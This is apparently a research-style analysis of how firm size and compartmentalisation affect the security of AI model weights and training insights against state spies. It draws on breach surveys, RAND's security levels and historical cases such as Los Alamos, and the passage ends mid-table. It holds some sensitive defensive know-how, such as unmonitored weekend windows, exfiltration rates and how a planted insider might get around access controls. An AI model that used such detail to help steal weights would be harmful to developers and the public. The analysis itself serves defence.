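In July 2026 SSI said that an investment from Nvidia would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August it had raised $7 billion and had more than 50 employees, about the size of the small team imagined earlier. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that SSI's founder, Sutskever, was saying nothing, but that one of its investors, Gavin Baker, had revealed when the company planned to launch its first model.

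More hints came from people with early access to an unnamed model. On about 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, which has backed SSI, wrote that he had just received access to the most important model release of the year. A Toronto researcher praised a model from an unnamed, low-profile company. Neither identified the developer, but commentators quickly guessed SSI. Rumours also spread that SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning after training. 机器之心 collected these clues for Chinese readers in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), within a day of Casado's post.

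The rumours about the method may be wrong, but anyone choosing targets could have learned from the news that SSI had money, chips, a famous founder and possibly an unusual technique. The Journal also reported that Sutskever was not using the methods he had worked on at OpenAI. If that is true, a state that had already stolen from OpenAI would still have a reason to steal from SSI.

Other small developers would give off much the same signals:

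| Signal | What it tells an attacker | How far a small team can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How large a model it can train | Partly, by renting through a cloud company |
| Power use | The size of the training site | Poorly at a large site, though other tenants can hide who uses it |
| Funding news | Which investors expect a valuable model | Poorly, because investors and suppliers talk |
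| Known researchers | What it may be working on, and whom to approach | Poorly for famous founders, better for junior staff |
| Published results | How good its models are | Well, by publishing nothing |

A company that needs only a small cluster has a better chance of going unnoticed. Colossus 1 uses about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, counting the whole site. At that rate, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 would need about 3 megawatts, which could easily pass for ordinary business computing. A cluster of 50,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts. If frontier training requires the larger cluster, the company has to hide as a tenant in someone else's data center, where the staff will know that someone is using a great many chips.

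Being overlooked has disadvantages too. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments share classified intelligence about threats with AI developers, which face state attackers that no company can handle alone. A developer whose own government barely knows about it is less likely to get that intelligence.

### Secrecy about what exists and how it is protected

A developer can hide that it has a valuable secret, or it can hide how it protects one. If attackers don't know that a new model exists, they have no special reason to start an operation. If they know about the model but not where the weights are or how they are monitored, they can still start one, but finding out takes time and may set off an alarm.

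The first kind of secrecy about a model ends no later than its release. Customers can then test the model and compare it with others, so a state can estimate what the weights are worth. As the SSI case suggests, investors and testers may end the secrecy earlier. A developer that never releases its best model can hide it for longer, but large developers can do this too.

Releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal the algorithmic insights behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may partly infer a model's design from its test results, its answers and how quickly it responds. They could easily see and copy the general idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. But a subtle training technique may leave no visible trace, and rivals might not suspect for years that it exists.

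A small developer's secret may lose its value before state attackers notice the developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They also report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, an insight that halves the computing power needed for training equals about eight months of the field's progress, and one that cuts it tenfold equals about 27 months. The advantage could last longer if the insight can be combined with others' discoveries.

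A developer can keep its defences secret even after it releases a model, because customers don't see its internal network. That secrecy is likely to diminish as employees and contractors leave and intruders explore the network. If a team of 50 loses 10% of its staff each year, five people leave with some knowledge of its defences. The developer can restore some secrecy by changing its systems, but only if the changes are harder to predict than the location of Mythos was.

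Nobody seems to have measured how long either kind of secrecy lasts at an AI company. Cryptographers generally assume that attackers will learn how a system works, and design it so that only the keys have to stay secret. A developer that follows this principle can still keep quiet about its defences, which slows attackers down, but it doesn't rely on that secrecy.

Some trading firms keep valuable secrets even though everyone knows they have them. Aschenbrenner says that several people at such firms told him they could destroy their employer's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the secrets mostly don't leak. He thinks AI developers could do the same, because probably only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. This is encouraging for a small team, but trading firms mainly have to worry about competitors, so their record is weak evidence that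 the same habits would stop an OC4 operation.

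## What do breach records show about size and security?

There are too few frontier developers to compare the breach rates of large and small ones. But many ordinary companies report breaches, and researchers can use their records to test one version of the counterargument, that the yearly chance of a breach grows faster than the organisation does.

### The UK government's survey

The best data on this question come from a yearly UK survey, because it questions a random sample of firms, whether or not they have had a breach. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, covers 2,112 businesses, which the polling company Ipsos questioned between August and December 2025. Some other surveys leave out small organisations, although these are the overwhelming majority, according to the *Cyber security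 breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*.

The survey's broadest measure includes any breach or attack that a firm noticed in the past 12 months, even accidents and attempts that its defences stopped. A firm can therefore count as a victim because its staff received a fraudulent email, and 51% of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. A narrower measure includes only cyber crimes, as defined by UK law and the official counting rules. About 44% of the businesses with a breach or attack had experienced such a crime.

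| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses questioned | 1,154 | 507 | 296 | 155 |
| Any breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

Larger firms are more likely to report both. But although a medium firm has dozens of times as many staff as a micro firm, it is less than three times as likely to experience a cyber crime.

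### A test for a diseconomy of scale

As with thefts, the expected number of incidents is a better measure than a percentage, so the first step is to turn each band's yearly rate r into a hazard,

h = −ln(1 − r)

This is the average number of incidents a year that would produce the rate r if incidents arrived independently. For two groups of firms with typical sizes N₁ and N₂, the exponent

β = ln(h₂/h₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

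measures how fast the hazard grows with size. If β is 1, the hazard is proportional to the number of staff. If β is above 1, risk per employee rises with size, which is a diseconomy of scale. If it is between 0 and 1, a larger firm has more risk in total but less per employee.

The table applies this to cyber crime in the UK survey. The typical sizes are guesses. Each of the first three is the geometric mean of its band's limits, and the one for large firms is set at 1,000 because that band has no upper limit.

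| | Typical staff | Hazard | Hazard per 100 staff | β from the band below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 3 | 0.19 | 6.2 | |
| Small | 22 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Medium | 112 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Large | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

From micro to medium firms, the hazard of cyber crime grows as staff numbers raised to the power β, with β = 0.29. The medium firm has 37 times the staff of the micro firm but only 2.8 times the hazard, so its risk per employee is about 13 times lower. If the hazard had grown in proportion to staff, nearly every medium firm would have suffered a cyber crime that year. For the broader measure of any breach or attack, β is only 0.18.

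The estimate of β depends little on the guessed firm sizes. If the typical micro firm has two or four employees instead of three, β is still between 0.26 and 0.31. Sampling error adds somewhat more uncertainty and could put β anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.4.

A more serious problem is that 93% of the businesses that suffered a cyber crime had suffered a phishing crime, which is a long way from the theft of model weights. The survey has separate figures for attacks that look more like one:

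| | All businesses | Medium | Large | β, medium to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 12% | 23% | 0.33 |
| Ransomware | 1% | 3% | 7% | 0.40 |
| Unauthorised access by staff, even by accident | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.32 |

These attacks increase faster with size than cyber crime as a whole, which has a β of 0.10 between the same two bands, but the increase is still far from a diseconomy. The ransomware figure would reach 1 only if the typical large firm had about 270 employees, barely above the minimum for its band. However, these numbers come from very few firms, since 6% of 155 is about nine.

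Incidents also aren't independent. Businesses that suffered any cyber crime had a median of three and a mean of 19, so a few firms must have had a great many. Across all businesses, the mean was about 3.6 cyber crimes in the year, whereas the hazard calculated from the 19% with at least one is 0.21. If the heavily attacked firms are mostly large, β for the number of crimes would be higher than β for having at least one. For theft of model weights, whether a firm has at least one incident is the more useful measure.

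### Larger samples of known incidents

Other datasets contain many more incidents but include only those that someone discovered and disclosed. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and similar records. Each incident compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a firm's information, so failed attempts are excluded. Cyentia, a security research firm, compared the number of incidents in each revenue tier with the number of firms in that tier.

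| Yearly revenue | Incidents relative to number of firms | Increase over the tier below |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.53 | |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2.1 | 4.0-fold |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7.2 | 3.4-fold |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 32 | 4.4-fold |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 77 | 2.4-fold |
| Over $100 billion | 620 | 8.1-fold |

Each tier has roughly ten times the revenue of the one below, so risk per dollar of revenue would be constant if incidents also rose tenfold from one tier to the next. With size measured by revenue, β is about 0.6 across all tiers.

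The top tier may be an exception. If its typical firm earns $200 billion and the typical firm in the tier below earns $25 billion, revenue rises eightfold, about as much as incidents do, and β is about 1. Very few companies are that large, and their incidents rarely go unnoticed. Anthropic has 5,300 employees and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee, or about $35 billion in total, so it would be in the tier below.

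The effect of size also seems to have weakened. In 2009 the same multiples ran from 0.24 in the bottom tier to 3,600 in the top tier, which gives a β of about 0.8. Cyentia speculates that criminals may have turned to easier targets while large firms spent more on security.

The result depends heavily on which firms are counted. Cyentia also modelled the yearly probability that a firm has at least one incident, and found it less than six times as high in the top tier as in the bottom one, which gives a β of less than 0.2. This model counted only firms that appeared in the incident database. Most small firms have no recorded incidents, and leaving them out makes small firms look riskier than they are.

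An earlier edition of the study found a much wider gap. Claims Journal (2020) reported a yearly chance of a breach of about 50% for the 250 largest US firms and 2% for small and mid-sized ones, a 34-fold difference in hazard. This gap would show a diseconomy of scale only if the largest firms were less than 34 times as large as the others. If the typical sizes were 50,000 and 50 employees, β would be 0.51.

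Some well-known sources can't be used for this test. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the telecoms company Verizon, draws on cases from police forces, forensic firms and others, and defines a breach as an incident in which unauthorised people gain access to protected data. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries (Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026)), but it doesn't include the firms that had none, so nobody can calculate a breach rate from it.

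Insurance claims have the same limitation. Of the 10,402 claims in NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 98% came from companies with revenue under $2 billion, which mostly reflects how many such companies there are. The claims also show that incidents cost more at large companies, where 24% cost at least $5 million, compared with 0.7% at the smaller ones. This pattern may not hold for frontier developers, because a small team's model can be worth as much to a thief as a large company's.

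### Larger firms have better defences

A breach rate reflects a firm's defences as well as its exposure, and large firms defend themselves much more thoroughly. In the UK survey, 12% of micro businesses review security risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 22% of small, 30% of medium and 48% of large ones. The share with a formal incident response plan rises from 21% of micro businesses to 57% of medium and 76% of large ones. Among large businesses, 84% train their staff in security, compared with 19% of all businesses.

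The figures for β therefore understate the effect of growth on a firm that keeps the same controls. If a medium firm's better defences stop half of the crimes that would have succeeded against a micro firm's defences, then β between the two would be 0.48 with equal defences, instead of 0.29. For β to reach 1 with equal defences, the medium firm's better defences would have to stop about 92% of those crimes, which seems high for the ordinary measures in the survey but is not impossible.

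For the same reason, breach records are weak evidence of what it costs to reach a given security level. They could show risk per employee falling as firms grow, even if large firms had to spend heavily to achieve it.

Preparedness doesn't always rise steadily with size. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, plotted preparedness scores against revenue in eight sectors, using data from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk. The scores form a U shape, especially in finance, with mid-size firms scoring lower than both small and large ones. The paper points to differences in basic technology, such as recovery systems and the software that collects security alerts.

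A fast-growing AI developer could pass through a similar weak period, when it has too many systems for a few people to oversee but hasn't yet built a large firm's controls. This is only an analogy, since the scores measure preparation rather than breaches, and frontier developers have far more money than most firms with similar headcounts.

### Biases in the records

Small firms probably miss more of the attacks on them than larger firms do. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that less sophisticated monitoring may partly explain the lower rates at micro and small businesses. If micro firms noticed only half of the cyber crimes they suffered and medium firms noticed all of them, the true β between them would be 0.10, not 0.29. For β to reach 1, the ratio of actual to recorded crimes would have to be about 13 times as high at medium firms as at micro firms.

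Specialised technology firms can overlook intrusions too. Attackers stole customers' prompts from three companies that host AI models, and the theft went on for months before outside researchers caught it, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

Disclosure rules make some large organisations look riskier than they are. Cyentia attributes the high incident rate among public bodies to stricter reporting requirements. It also suspects that holding companies look bad partly because the records count their subsidiaries' incidents as theirs. Firms may also leave embarrassing or complicated details out of their disclosures. When Cyentia ranked the ways attackers get in, attacks through a supplier's software came ninth in official disclosures from 2024, but third in news reports and other current sources. This gap matters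 for AI developers because several of their recent incidents involved suppliers.

These biases mostly make large firms look worse than they are, but state espionage could make them look better than they are. Most recorded attackers are criminals who take whatever they can get. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes an explanation that many attacks depend less on a victim's industry or revenue than on whether its passwords have been stolen or its devices are unpatched. A spy who wants one particular secret targets a firm that holds it and tries to avoid detection, which would keep the breach out of the records.

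Cyentia's data for 2024 show that who attacks an organization depends heavily on what it has. Criminal gangs carried out the most attacks on health care, while the three groups that most often attacked public bodies were Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and GhostEmperor, which security researchers link to China.

Even a strong diseconomy in espionage could be invisible in general statistics. Suppose spies succeed each year against 0.1% of medium firms and 3% of large ones. The β for espionage alone would be about 1.6. But if every one of those cases were discovered and added to the UK cyber crime figures, the overall β between medium and large firms would rise only from 0.10 to 0.12.

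The risk of insider theft is similarly hard to judge from these records. Among Cyentia's nine types of incident, insider misuse has ranked no higher than fourth since 2009, and its share has fallen. This suggests that employees are not the main danger at an ordinary company, but it is weaker evidence about a developer whose weights are valuable enough to justify years of effort to recruit one employee.

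### What carries over to AI developers

For ordinary crime, the records support a fairly modest effect of size. A developer with 5,000 staff has 50 times the headcount of one with 100, but only about three times the breach hazard if β is 0.29. With Cyentia's 0.6, it has about 11 times the hazard, assuming revenue and staff grow together.

The data are a weak basis for these comparisons. The UK survey puts a company with 250 employees in the same size band as Anthropic. The sector closest to AI development, information and communication, includes just 81 of the surveyed businesses. The share of businesses in that sector that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in one year, which could reflect better defences but could also be partly chance.

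The records also cover only the break-in, the first part of a theft. They include almost no data on how often intruders go on to reach the weights, and that rate can matter more than the number of break-ins, as the earlier example of minor systems showed.

### The public record on stolen weights

Thefts of model weights would be the most direct evidence. The earlier finding that no such theft had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025 still seems to hold for frontier developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* did note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described access to internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models on its site.

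The closest case to the theft of a frontier model came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. An intruder used internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the exposed material included the weights of unfinished models. The models belonged to customers of a hosting company, so the case doesn't show that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

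The attackers probably wanted access they could resell rather than weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a financially motivated group and links the case to a wider crime wave of hackers stealing and reselling access to AI models. Later that month, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. If criminals seeking access to resell can reach unfinished weights, a state that wants the weights has reason to try the same route.

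Fireworks had 304 employees, according to Bordeaux (2026). That would make it a large business by the UK survey's definition, but it is tiny compared with Anthropic or OpenAI. It was breached despite its small headcount, and its thousands of customers gave attackers many accounts to target.

The case also shows that such facts can take weeks to become public. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October and published a notice three days later, when it had seen no sign that model data had leaked. According to 杨's account, it disclosed on 9 November that unfinished weights had been exposed. A developer that never noticed the intrusion could not have disclosed it.

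A clean record at frontier developers is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose five developers have each held valuable weights for four years without a known theft. Even if every theft became public, a yearly theft risk of 14% per developer would produce such a record one time in 20. The yearly risk could be 26% with the same chance of a clean record if only half of thefts became public, and 78% if only one in ten did.

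Comparing large and small developers would take far more data. Suppose the true yearly risk of a breach is 2% at large developers and 1% at small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,500 developer-years of data from each group, or about 250 years of records from ten large and ten small developers.

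## Can a small compartmented team reach high security more cheaply?

Breach statistics can't show whether a small frontier developer is safer than a large one, but we can work out roughly what a small one would have to do. Besides staying small, it could use compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that each person or system can reach only the part it needs. In a compartmented team of 40, at most 40 people would know any of the secrets, and none of them would know them all. However, 40 people may be too few to run the controls.

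### How compartments tighten from level to level

In RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the main way to protect those insights. They define five levels of protection, which correspond to the attackers OC1 to OC5, as the levels for weights do. A developer can choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, for example.

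They illustrate the levels with an invented company in which one team has found a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, on another team, is deciding which training data to collect and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | What separates the two teams | What Dr Chen receives | What an intruder in her team's systems can get |
|---|---|---|---|
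| 1 | Nothing, since any employee can log in | The full recipe | The full recipe |
| 2 | Managers' judgement about who needs to know | A summary | Her team's work and the summary |
| 3 | Access lists that software enforces, and logged transfers | A summary without the techniques | The same, at the risk of setting off an alert |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys, and two approvals per transfer | A similar summary, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy | The same, even with full control of her team's servers |
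| 5 | Separate buildings, networks, suppliers and staff | A similar summary, carried over on a drive under a two-person rule | The same, with no digital route to the other team |

Level 2 costs little, but it depends on managers' discipline. At level 3, the developer writes down what each compartment contains and who belongs to it. Each compartment gets a codeword, and its members sign a confidentiality agreement that names it. Software also monitors for unusual patterns, such as one person requesting material from several compartments.

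Suppose a foreign state gets an agent hired onto Dr Chen's team. At level 3, the agent might change the access list by becoming an administrator or tricking one. At level 4, the other team's encryption keys are in a separate system, so an administrator on Dr Chen's team could copy the files but not read them. The operating system stops even privileged users from opening another compartment's files or inspecting its running programs. The developer also removes most of the databases and file stores the teams used to share. To get the recipe, the agent would have to join the other team or recruit someone on it.

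These barriers limit what the agent can take, but they don't help identify the agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that planted employees remain difficult to detect at level 4. The agent can still steal everything in their own compartment and anything colleagues inadvertently tell them. Only level 5 bans people from working in two of the most sensitive compartments, so a senior researcher at level 4 might have legitimate access to several.

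Compartments also make a complete theft more expensive. Suppose a $10 million operation has a 40% chance of success. If one success opens everything, the attacker has a 40% chance of getting all the secrets. If there are four compartments and each needs its own operation, the attacker pays $40 million for a chance of

0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6%

of getting all four. On average it still gets 1.6 of them, so compartments help most when one piece is worth little without the others.

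### What the experts disagreed about

Twenty experts, most of them security specialists, took part in the workshop behind RAND's levels. They agreed that compartments are essential for protecting insights and that insiders and human spies are among the main threats, but they disagreed strongly about measures that would slow research. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would be disruptive. They differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth that much disruption.

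The disruption would be considerable. At level 4, staff can work remotely only from approved offices, need permission to travel abroad and must submit for review any papers or blog posts that touch on sensitive work. Guards may search their bags as they leave. People with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Level 5 bans all remote work on insights, and some staff may have to live on site.

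A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let R be a developer's yearly research budget, x the fraction that the restrictions waste, V the cost of losing its secrets and d the reduction in the yearly chance of theft. The restrictions pay for themselves if

d × V > x × R

For example, a small developer might spend $500 million a year, mostly on chips, and lose a fifth of its productivity to the restrictions, which costs it $100 million a year. If a theft would cost it $1 billion, the restrictions have to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. A developer 20 times as large, with 20 times as much to lose, needs the same reduction. Lost productivity grows with spending, so a large developer doesn't get its usual advantage of spreading a fixed cost over more revenue.

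But a small team has less to gain from internal compartments. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, a team of 40 has only a 0.4% chance each year of including a newly compromised insider, so most of the benefit that justifies the cost of compartments has to come from stopping hackers.

Compartmentalization also makes AI assistants less useful, because they work best with broad access to a company's information. Fortune (2026) quotes a description of this as "kind of a Catch-22", because an assistant with enough information to do its job has access to too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an internal assistant may reveal one compartment's secrets to someone in another. A developer can give each compartment its own assistant, but each assistant will then have information about only part of the work. A small team that relies on agents to make up for its size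 would be affected more than most.

### Running the controls with 40 people

A small team spends less on security measures that scale with its people, sites and software. For example, even the strictest repeat-screening schedule in the SL5 draft would require only about three reviews a month for a team of 40.

Other jobs, such as watching for alarms day and night, take about the same number of people at a developer of any size. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person working 40 hours a week for 46 weeks covers 1,840 of them, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes about 4.8 people. If two people must always be on watch, so that nobody can switch off the monitoring alone, the team needs about ten.

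It also needs separation of duties, a rule that the person who runs a system is not the one who checks it. Level 4 adds specialist work, such as testing each compartment's defences, verifying hardware and detecting hidden radio transmitters. A lean version might look like this, using invented numbers:

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Watching alarms and logs, two at a time | 10 |
| Running the computer systems and managing the encryption keys, with a deputy for each job | 4 |
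| Vetting, insider risk and building security | 2 |
| Finding software flaws, testing defences and checking hardware | 4 |
| Research | 20 |
| Total | 40 |

Half of the team now works on security, and only 20 people are left for research. In four compartments, that is five researchers each.

Absences are a problem in groups this small. Suppose each person is away 15% of the time and two members of a compartment must approve any transfer out of it. If only two members can give approval, both are present on 72% of days. If four can, at least two are present on nearly 99% of days, but then almost everyone in the compartment is an approver.

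Level 4 also requires people in powerful roles to take holidays and rotate duties, because a stand-in may notice misuse that the regular person was hiding. In a compartment of five, the stand-in may have to come from another compartment, which would give one person access to half of the team's secrets and defeat much of the purpose of dividing them.

The team would need fewer staff if it monitored only during office hours. Over a long weekend, nobody would be watching for 87 hours, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If hardware limits outbound data to ten megabits per second, a thief could copy about a fifth of a two-terabyte set of weights in that time. A strict limit can therefore replace much of the out-of-hours monitoring for weights, though not for insights. The team could instead hire an outside monitoring company, but that company's staff would become insiders too.

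Money is a smaller obstacle than headcount. At $500,000 each, 20 security staff cost $10 million a year, little compared with the cost of a frontier cluster. A team that wants 40 researchers can hire the security staff as well and grow to 60. If 20 is roughly the minimum, security staff would make up a third of a team of 60, a fifth of 100 and a tenth of 200. To match the 5.2% share that Anthropic reported in 2025, a developer with 20 security staff would need about 385 people in total.

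A small developer can therefore probably reach level 4 at a lower total cost than a company of thousands, which has far more systems and people to reorganise. But the cheapest workable size is likely nearer 100 people than 40, unless a landlord or government provides much of the security.

### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known attempt to protect a research secret with compartments. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak of 125,310 employees and estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it up to August 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, most of them never knew what they were helping to make. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand people.

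Compartments did not stop people on the Manhattan Project from talking. Counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). That is about three leak cases per 1,000 people who worked on the project. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and some were trivial. In 1943, for example, several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

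Los Alamos itself was strict towards outsiders but fairly open inside. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes two guarded fences, security clearances for everyone, censored letters and severe limits on travel. But inside the main technical area, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let people read any document that would help them work more effectively, and did not regulate conversation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, complained that scientists were discussing too much of the project at their weekly colloquium. The two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Even this vetted group left documents unsecured, and night patrols confiscated about 30 a week.

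At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union during World War II, and what they could reveal depended on their jobs. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) explains that Oscar Seborer, who worked on the electrical circuits that fired the bomb's detonators, had only a limited view of the project. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist, knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major role in developing it. His information was almost certainly the most useful to the Soviet Union.

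Stricter compartments might have kept Fuchs from learning about work outside his own, but he would still have known about implosion, one of the laboratory's most valuable secrets. The added restrictions could also have delayed the bomb. Groves did forbid discussion of other sites' production schedules, although Los Alamos needed that information.

The laboratory's record also suggests that the earlier illustrative rate of betrayal, 1 in 10,000 people per year, may be too low for a team with a secret that a major power badly wants. If about 2,000 people worked there from spring 1943 to August 1945, four spies is roughly one for every 1,200 person-years. At that rate, a team of 40 would have a 3.3% chance each year of including a newly compromised insider, about eight times the chance at the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the Soviet Union was then an American ally and some scientists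 sympathised with it.

Careful surveillance did not find the spies in time. Groves had the physicist Leo Szilard watched throughout the war, even after security officials found nothing and recommended stopping. According to the Department of Energy, he reasoned that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. The same reasoning applies to AI insights. But Szilard was not a spy. Fuchs, who was, confessed only in 1950, and the FBI didn't learn about Seborer until 1955.

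### Lockheed's Skunk Works and later secret programmes

The Skunk Works, a secret design group at the aircraft maker Lockheed, is a more encouraging example of a small team. Kelly Johnson started it in 1943 to build a jet fighter, the XP-80. He picked 22 engineers from around the company and gave the group its own workshop and purchasing department, according to *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*. The team delivered the aircraft in 143 days.

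Johnson's management rules, which Lockheed Martin publishes, limit a project's staff to 10–25% of the usual number and strictly control outsiders' access. But they also call for few reports and less duplicate inspection. RAND's higher security levels, by contrast, require several independent layers of defence, second approvals and thorough logs. The Skunk Works was fast partly because it cut out checks, so an AI developer shouldn't expect to match its speed while meeting RAND's level 4. The Skunk Works' history is also better evidence about speed than about resistance to spies.

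The United States still uses small groups like this in special access programmes, which add restrictions to an ordinary security clearance. Under a 2009 executive order, the number of people with access to such a programme should ordinarily be reasonably small. The government doesn't publish how many people have access to these programmes or how many leaks have occurred, so outsiders can't calculate how often they fail.

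Someone can leak secrets long after leaving a project. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, left its manufacturer in 1986. In 2010 a jury convicted him of offences that included helping China design a stealthy exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile. Former members of a small AI team would pose the same risk for as long as the team's insights remained valuable.

### Building the team inside a large company

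The Skunk Works was a small group inside a large company. Lockheed was building about 28 aircraft a day when Johnson set it up. For the U-2 spy plane, his next major secret project, he was cleared to tell only two Lockheed executives, according to Core Memory's *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works*. The two agreed that he could run both design and manufacture inside the Skunk Works. Within the government, Time reported, even Curtis LeMay, the head of the Strategic Air Command, didn't know about the project at the start.

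A large AI developer could also put 40 or 60 carefully chosen people in a separate building, with their own network and encryption keys. This is the best reply to the idea that small companies have a security advantage. In the earlier invented example, reaching SL4 would cost a small developer $60 million, or 30% of its revenue. If a large developer with $20 billion in revenue could build an equally secure unit for the same price, it would spend 0.3% of its revenue.

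The parent company could also solve some of the small team's staffing problems. It could keep a reserve of vetted employees to cover for absences, and share secrets with them only when they were called in. It could lend the team hardware specialists for a week, so the team wouldn't have to employ them all year. An independent team can hire consultants, but it has less choice over who they are and less time to get to know them.

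Outside money also matters, even for a secret team within a large company. In 1955 the CIA sent a $1.25 million cheque to Johnson's home because Lockheed needed cash before the two had signed a $22.5 million contract for 20 U-2s, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

But a parent company can't share everything with the unit without making it less secure. RAND's level 4 calls for compartments to share as few systems as possible, so the unit can't simply use the company's chat service, code repository or administrators. If the company's central security staff monitor the unit, they become insiders too. At level 5, the unit may need its own suppliers.

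If 2,000 researchers at a company know its current training methods, moving 40 of them into a new, secure building protects only what those 40 discover next, because the other 1,960 still know the current methods. An independent team that was secretive from the start doesn't have this problem, unless its founders brought their main ideas from a large company.

Executives may be the hardest people to keep out. Johnson's superiors let him run his projects largely on his own, but at an AI company, the heads of research, products and finance would all want to know how the next model was progressing. If ten executives insisted on full briefings, the number of people who knew a 40-person unit's secrets would rise by 25%.

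Still, the reply seems right for new discoveries and models in training. The security benefits come from the small unit, and a company of any size can create one if its leaders are willing to stay outside it.

### Combining ideas and releasing the model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say Level 5's ban on working in two top compartments is particularly difficult for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Dr Chen's summary answers her question, but it won't help her notice that her data could make a different recipe possible.

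One solution is to let a few people work across all the compartments. If two of the unit's 20 researchers know everything, the number who could give away all the secrets falls from 20 to two. Someone trying to recruit a spy will concentrate on those two if they can be identified, so they need the closest vetting and monitoring. Fuchs was in a similar position, because his broad knowledge made him valuable to both Los Alamos and the Soviet Union.

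Software can do some of the combining instead. Level 3 includes systems that assemble the secret parts of a program only when a job runs, then remove the assembled copy or restrict access to it. This lets a training run use all of the team's insights without leaving a complete copy for every researcher to read. However, whoever diagnoses a failed run may need to see how the parts interact.

Selling the model moves the weights from the unit into a much larger organisation. This can also expose some of the unit's insights because, according to RAND's report, access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

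The U-2 project expanded in the same way. Johnson told Time that he began with "23 fellows". By 1955, the plan for operating the aircraft included 357 posts at headquarters, a test site and three foreign bases, not counting many Air Force support staff. Once flights over the Soviet Union began in 1956, Soviet radar tracked them, so the Soviets, the main people the secrecy was aimed at, knew that the aircraft existed.

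## Do these diseconomies weaken the claim that security keeps newcomers out?

A team of about 100 people might reach a high security level for less money than a company of thousands. It could still struggle to enter the market, because a newcomer has to pay for security before it has customers, and some of the costs are fixed regardless of team size.

### A cost model

Suppose that a developer of size s pays

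F + v·s^β

to reach a given security level. F is the fixed cost, v sets the scale of the other costs, and β measures how fast those other costs grow. The cost per unit of size is

F/s + v·s^(β−1)

A growing developer spreads F more thinly, but if β is above 1, the last term rises. Cost per unit is lowest where

s^β = F/(v(β−1))

The table uses invented figures. F is $400 million, v is $1 million, β is 2 and s counts staff in hundreds. The fourth column shows the same developers with β set to 1, which means no diseconomy of scale.

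| Staff | Total cost | Cost per 100 staff | Cost per 100 staff if β is 1 | Cost of adding the next 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $425 million | $85 million | $81 million | $11 million |
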